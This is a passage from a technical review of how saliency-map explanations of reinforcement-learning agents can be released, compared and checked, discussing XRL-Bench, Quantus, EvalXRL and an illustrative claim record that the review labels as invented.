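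Most of this volume must be training history, because the 16 final policy networks have fewer than 5,000 weights each and would together fit in less than half a megabyte. With the history, others can replay the recorded actions and check that they lead to the recorded states and rewards. Liu points out that this check cannot prove that the record was made honestly, and he has not tested the replay on different hardware. The study demonstrates a way of keeping records, but its tasks were far simpler than Atari games and it did not use saliency maps.

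### A minimum list for the agent

The seven items below would let others examine the agent in a saliency study's figures and train comparable agents. Researchers do not need to release every weight update.

1. The checkpoint behind each map, with its training step and a checksum. An agent's attention shifts during training, and the files behind a link can change, as the pretrained models for baby-a3c did.
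2. The number of agents trained, the score of each, and the rule for choosing which to show. Without these, readers could mistake an agent like Liu's selected one for a typical product of its training.
3. The rule for picking actions. Liu combined rules extracted from several agents' play into one policy for Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a jointed arm. The policy averaged −443 when he extracted the rules from randomly sampled actions and −142 when he used each agent's most probable action, as he did in testing. Scores closer to zero are better, so the mismatch had made the method look much worse than it was.
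4. The displayed inputs as the network received them, any memory contents, the network's outputs, and how the team chose the inputs. Videos are no substitute if they merge frames or hide part of the screen, and a few episodes can give a one-sided picture of how the agent plays.
5. The exact game version, sticky-action setting, frame skip, reward and image preparation. Without the sticky-action setting, for instance, readers cannot judge Greydanus and colleagues' explanation of how their Pong agent played.
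6. The training code, with every setting, the unit of training length and the library versions. A wrong guess at the replay buffer size alone can change which objects a DQN agent attends to.
7. The displayed agent's scores over many episodes. A single episode, which is all that Greydanus and colleagues published for Breakout, is not a usable target for retraining.

The network's weights and the recorded frames take little space. A standard network with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 neurons has about 1.7 million weights, or just under 7 MB at four bytes each. An episode of 2,000 preprocessed frames of 84 by 84 pixels adds about 14 MB before compression.

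Releasing results for each trained agent is more useful than releasing only an average, because a second team can then see whether its own agent falls within the normal range for the method. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, trained up to 100 agents per method and task, and released their code, hyperparameters and raw results.

### When the agent cannot be released

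Some agents are too large or commercially valuable to publish. Other researchers may still be able to check a large agent by rebuilding it. Pineau and colleagues note that teams reproduced the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release. They also found that most submissions from industry reported providing code by the final deadline, though sharing code gives away less than sharing a trained agent.

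Hosted access would allow some of the checks. Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs, so an outside team could apply them through a service that returned the raw output for every action. Greydanus and colleagues' method would take 257 queries per frame, or about 514,000 for a 2,000-frame episode. But gradients and relevance propagation require access to the network's internals, and the sanity check requires randomising its weights. The owner could also change or withdraw the service.

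A company that keeps its agent private could publish a smaller one, just as Pineau and colleagues suggest adding results on public data when the main dataset is confidential. Outsiders could then test the method on the smaller agent, but they would still have to trust the company's claims about the private one.

### When the software no longer runs

Old libraries and game versions are a practical problem even for small agents. Huang and colleagues observe, for instance, that the reference program for IMPALA is no longer maintained. Software such as Docker can package a program with the operating-system components and libraries it needs, which should delay the problem.

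Stored inputs and outputs also let another team check a rebuilt copy of the network. If the release includes the weights as plain arrays, the team can rebuild the network in a current library and run the stored inputs through it. Matching outputs would show that the copy behaves like the original on those inputs. A mismatch would reveal mistakes, such as wrongly scaled pixels, that might otherwise produce plausible but incorrect maps. This check doesn't require a working version of the game, but a retest that changes the game does, and the team would first have to confirm that the agent still reaches its original scores in that version.

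### Should a good claim need the original agent?

For a general claim, such as that DQN agents with large replay buffers rely on the bricks in Breakout, retraining is a stronger test than examining the original checkpoint, because a finding that held for only one checkpoint would be of little interest. Some researchers might argue that any worthwhile claim should survive retraining, and that the checkpoint is therefore unnecessary.

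Many claims in saliency papers are about a particular agent, such as the Enduro agent that seemed to attend to the mountains. If a team retrains the agent and the new one doesn't support the claim, they cannot tell whether the original explanation was wrong or the two agents learned different things. Agents can learn different things even on simple tasks. Liu found that his independently trained pole-balancing agents chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, although only two actions were available.

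With the original checkpoint, the team could run the same test on both agents. If the claim failed for both, the original explanation was probably wrong. If it held only for the original agent, the explanation was right about that agent but did not generalise. Releasing all the agents from a study would make this comparison possible from the start. At 7 MB each, ten Atari agents would need only about 70 MB.

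## How can evaluations of explanations be shared and compared?

Releasing an agent lets other teams examine it, but two teams' saliency-map scores are comparable only if both measured the same thing in the same way. XRL-Bench, a benchmark published in 2024, provides shared agents, recorded states and metrics for such comparisons. It includes two Atari games with image inputs, but only one agent per game and no scores for random maps. It scores maps but not the claims people draw from them, so those claims would need a separate record.

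### What two evaluations must have in common

Huber and colleagues evaluated SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' method on a DQN agent playing Breakout, as did *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The two evaluations differ in almost every other respect, so their results are hard to combine.

| | Huber and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Their own DQN agent | Another DQN agent, trained separately |
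| States | 1,000 | 3,776 recorded state–action pairs |
| Output measured | Q-value and advantage of the chosen action | Whether the action stays the same; change in the prediction |
| Metric | Reveal the most salient pixels first | Hide pixels or add noise to them |
| Replacement for hidden pixels | Black or random noise | Zeros |
| Saliency settings | Tuned on the metric | Defaults from the original code |
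| Random map for comparison | Yes | No |

LIME did best on most of Huber and colleagues' Breakout measures, and DeepSHAP, which they did not test, did well in XRL-Bench. The two papers do not show which method is better.

To be comparable, evaluations have to use the same agent file, because two DQN agents can rely on different objects even if they score equally well. They also have to use the same states, or at least states drawn by the same rule. Teams also use "fidelity" to refer to different measurements. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a common test that involves removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. This test measures the effect on the agent's reward, while the insertion metric measures the network's output on a single frame.

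A random map shows what score a method would get without any information about the agent. The simplest way to use one is to score both maps on each state sᵢ and average the differences:

dᵢ = m(map, sᵢ) − m(random map, sᵢ)

Here m is the metric. An average near zero means the method ranked the pixels no better than chance. The subtraction does not put different metrics on one scale, so a difference of 0.2 in action agreement cannot be compared with a difference of 0.2 in Q-value.

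### How XRL-Bench works

XRL-Bench has six environments. In four of them, the agent receives a list of numbers: Cart Pole (4 numbers), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty (520). In Breakout and Pong, it receives images. Dunk City Dynasty is a commercial basketball game from NetEase, where the benchmark's developers work. The benchmark includes one trained agent for each environment and a dataset of its play, so another team can rerun the evaluation without training anything.

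The Atari agents are less well documented than the data, and the paper gives no scores for them. Their inputs are 84 by 84 pixels with three layers. If those layers are the colour channels of a single frame, the input does not show which way the ball is moving. Users can load their own agents through the same interface, but the published results include no retrained agents.

Five explanation methods work on images: SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, and three based on gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual frame. DeepSHAP passes each input's contribution back through the network, and GradientSHAP combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients. TabularLIME and TabularSHAP work on lists of numbers. TabularSHAP is a new method that trains decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

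Four metrics measure fidelity:

- AIM sets the K most important inputs to zero and records how often the agent still picks the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same with the K least important inputs. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the K most important inputs and records how much the prediction changes. Higher is better.
- PGU adds the noise to the K least important inputs. Lower is better.

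The team describes AUM as a measure of disparity but treats a higher score as better in its tables, which makes sense only if AUM measures agreement. Each final score is the area under the curve as K grows. An image has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 input values, so for Breakout and Pong the team used only every tenth value of K.

The fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), measures how much the map e(x) changes when the input x changes slightly to x′:

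RIS = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The outer maximum is over nearby inputs, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero in the overall ratio. The inner fractions divide pixel by pixel, so a second team also needs to know how the code handles black pixels, which fill much of a Breakout frame. A lower RIS is better, but it measures stability and not correctness, so a map that never changed would get a perfect score of 0 even if it were wrong.

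### What XRL-Bench found

When the inputs were lists of numbers, TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons. For image inputs, Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful than perturbation-based ones, but the evidence for this is mixed.

The paper has no random maps, but its results allow a rough comparison with chance. A random map ranks the pixels in random order, so its K most important and K least important pixels are both random sets of K pixels. Its AIM and AUM should therefore be equal on average, and the gap between a method's AIM and AUM shows how far that method is above chance.

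| Method | Breakout: AIM | AUM | Gap | Pong: AIM | AUM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.468 | 0.111 | 0.160 | 0.049 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.395 | 0.114 | 0.153 | 0.039 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.360 | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.041 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.002 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.017 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.001 |

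In Breakout, the gradient methods score far above chance and SARFA barely above it. In Pong, all the gaps are small, and the two perturbation methods look no better than random maps. The noise metrics, PGI and PGU, give a different result for Pong. They should also be equal for a random map, but the gap between them is 0.875 for SARFA, 1.269 for Greydanus and colleagues' method and 1.572 for DeepSHAP. On PGI alone, both perturbation methods beat DeepSHAP and integrated gradients. The paper reports no error bars for any of these figures.

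Several features of the benchmark may favour the gradient methods. These methods produce both positive and negative scores, and Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs by raw score and by absolute size, then kept the better result. SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' method produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and there is no better result to choose. If the gradient methods used a black reference image, a common default, they also treat a missing pixel as black, as the metric does. Setting pixels to zero also erases bricks from Breakout's black screen but adds black marks to Pong's brown background.

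Flappy Bird shows another reason to include a baseline. The agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. If masking made the network always do nothing, its actions would match the original agent's about 91% of the time, no matter which inputs were masked.

### Maintenance and later work

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Fuxi AI Lab's *XRL-Bench*. Its README invites contributions, but the leaderboards in an undated copy show the paper's own figures and no entries from other teams. The Dunk City Dynasty environment runs only on Python 3.8, while the other listed environments with numerical inputs need 3.9 or later, so a user cannot run them all in one installation. The sample program also misspells a variable, so it would stop with an error if run as printed.

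Later work has moved towards testing whether explanations are useful. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares explanations by asking users to identify agents' goals. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL, which has no results yet. They plan to damage agents deliberately, for example by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, and to have a language model repair them with the help of one explanation method. The score is

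(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where P is the agent's performance after the repair, before it, and without the fault. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points and the undamaged one 100. If the language model repairs the agent to 76 points with saliency maps and to 60 without any explanation, the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, and the maps get credit for the difference of 0.2. Each combination of fault and method will have at least six runs.

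Because the researchers know the fault, they can check whether an explanation led to a real improvement. Xiong and colleagues describe a similar practical case. Bots in a fighting game repeated an attack before using a special skill, and TabularSHAP indicated that the game was marking the skill as unavailable. After engineers found and fixed a bug in the programming interface, the bots learned the correct sequence.

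EvalXRL would still not measure whether a map marks the right pixels. The language model might recognise a common bug without the map, so the comparison without an explanation matters. The instructions and examples packaged with a method could also affect its score, so Rachum and colleagues plan to publish every package. They predict that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than its cause. The first version may not cover saliency maps, because the team plans to start with three or four methods and saliency is fourth on its list. None of the planned environments is an Atari game.

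### Using Quantus on agents

Quantus is a general toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of metrics: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic. Axiomatic metrics check whether a method obeys stated mathematical rules. XRL-Bench covers only fidelity and stability, so Quantus could add, for example, the sanity check with randomised weights.

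The Quantus toolkit works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and has more than 30 metrics, according to PyPI's *Quantus* page. The page also recommends recording the release version because the software keeps changing. Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* listing gives July 2025 as the date of the last code change.

Quantus metrics typically expect a classifier, a batch of inputs, their labels and their maps. To use them on an Atari agent, a team would have to make these changes:

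1. Replace the label with the action the agent chose on the original frame, and keep that action fixed while the metric alters the frame. Otherwise the metric may start measuring a different action halfway through.
2. Wrap the network so that it returns one list of numbers, such as the policy outputs or the Q-values, with or without a softmax.
3. Store the memory of a recurrent agent and restore it before every query. The function under test is then f(x) = π(x, h), with the memory h held constant.
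4. Set which stacked frames the metric alters and what replaces the hidden pixels, as for the saliency maps themselves.
5. Supply the outlines of objects for localization metrics. Game memory can provide their positions, but an outline shows only where the ball is and not whether the agent uses it.
6. Calculate uncertainty by episode, not by frame.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) offers an alternative to random maps by comparing an explanation with its own inverse, and Quantus includes its code for many metrics. Standard code removes some accidental differences between studies but does not establish that a metric is valid. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) addresses that problem and introduces MetaQuantus, a companion tool for identifying reliable metrics.

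### Three ways to share evaluations

A common benchmark makes comparison easy, because every team uses the same agents, states and code. Its main weakness is that teams can tune their methods to it. If a team tries 20 equally good settings, and each score has an independent random error of 0.1, the best score will be about 0.19 too high on average. The organisers can reduce this problem by keeping some agents and states secret until the final evaluation. They also need several agents per game, or teams will tune their methods to the peculiarities of one network.

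A benchmark for saliency maps also lacks a set of correct answers, because nobody knows everything a trained agent relies on. Researchers can establish some of those answers by controlling what the agent sees. Rachum and colleagues describe a study by Olson and colleagues in which a Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship. Any map that marks the ship as important for that agent must be wrong. But this shows only what the agent cannot use, and methods that find such an obvious flaw might miss subtler ones.

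Teams can also deposit their raw maps and states with the paper. A thousand maps of 84 by 84 pixels take about 28 MB at four bytes per value, and the matching stacks of four frames take another 28 MB. Others can then calculate the rank correlation between two methods' maps or apply a measure developed after the paper appeared, though fidelity metrics also require the checkpoint. However, the authors still choose the states, and the maps contain no evidence about how the agent behaves when the game changes.

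A public record of claims about agents' behaviour would list each claim with its test and result, so that failed explanations remained visible along with successful ones. Testing a claim takes more work than calculating a score, and the result depends on how well someone translates the claim into a test. Authors might also register only claims they expect to pass. The record would show whether a particular prediction came true, but it would not reveal everything an agent relies on.

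### An example of a claim record

The record below is an illustration, not an adopted standard, and its agent and results are invented. The claim follows the form Atrey and colleagues use, and the test uses ToyBox, whose Breakout wall has 18 columns of bricks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | DQN checkpoint trained on ToyBox Breakout, identified by training step and checksum; no sticky actions |
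| States | 50 ball positions and directions from the agent's own games, each combined with a tunnel in each of the 18 columns: 900 states |
| Saliency settings | Change in the Q-value of the chosen action; circular blur, applied to the latest frame only; exact widths, spacing and code version in the attached file |
| Claim | The tunnel is salient, therefore the agent has learned to detect a tunnel in any column, resulting in a return that sends the ball to that column |
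| Prediction for the map | In at least 15 of the 18 positions, the tunnel's column is brighter than the median of the other 17 |
| Prediction for behaviour | On the next return, the ball reaches the tunnel's column in at least 150 of 900 trials |
| Date fixed | Both predictions deposited with a time stamp before the first trial |
| Retrained agents | Ten, with the same settings and new seeds |
| Failure | Either prediction is false for the original agent; a claim about the training recipe fails if fewer than eight retrained agents meet both |
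| Invalid test | The agent misses the ball in more than 10% of trials, or scores below its usual range in the unmodified game |
| Result | Tunnel brighter in 16 of 18 positions; ball reaches it in 57 of 900 trials; one retrained agent meets both predictions |
| Verdict | The claim fails for this agent and for the recipe |

The behavioural threshold comes from what an agent would do if it ignored the tunnel. Let p_c be the chance that its next return reaches column c. The ball can reach only one column first, so these chances add up to at most 1. With 50 trials per column, the expected number of hits is

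50 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₈) ≤ 50

An agent that always aimed at the centre would hit the tunnel in all 50 trials with a central tunnel and in none of the others. It would score 50 out of 900, the same as an agent that spread its shots evenly. The record requires a score of 150.

The map prediction has a similar safeguard. If the brightness of each column never changed, the tunnel would be brighter than the median in exactly nine positions. The map prediction is still the weaker test, because blurring the edges of a gap may alter the image more than blurring solid bricks. In the invented result, the tunnel affects the agent's Q-values, but the agent does not aim at it. If the record had included only the map prediction, this result would have counted as a success.

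If someone objects that the agent aims at tunnels over several returns, that is a different claim and should get its own entry, with the failed claim left in place. The thresholds of 15, 150 and eight are judgement calls, but setting them beforehand prevents the team from choosing thresholds the agent happens to pass.

### Existing precedents and the needs named by reviews

Different projects have already adopted parts of such a record. Huang and colleagues collect training runs with their settings and software versions, but not explanations. The PyPI package *xdrl* (August 2026) lets users attach a code version to an analysis of an agent's network. Rachum and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned statistical tests before running their benchmark, but these concern explanation methods, not claims about particular agents.

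Saulières says the field needs more comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and dedicated user interfaces. Of the 238 papers in his survey that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 (23%) include a user study. He asks for a unified way of comparing methods, but also for more varied metrics suited to each type of explanation.

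One test Saulières describes uses the board game Connect Four. An agent sees only the cells that an explanation method marks as important, and researchers count how often it wins. This gives different methods a common task, but it measures whether the marked cells are enough to play well, and the original agent may have used different information. A field could meet all four needs on Saulières' list without releasing trained agents or testing claims on retrained ones.
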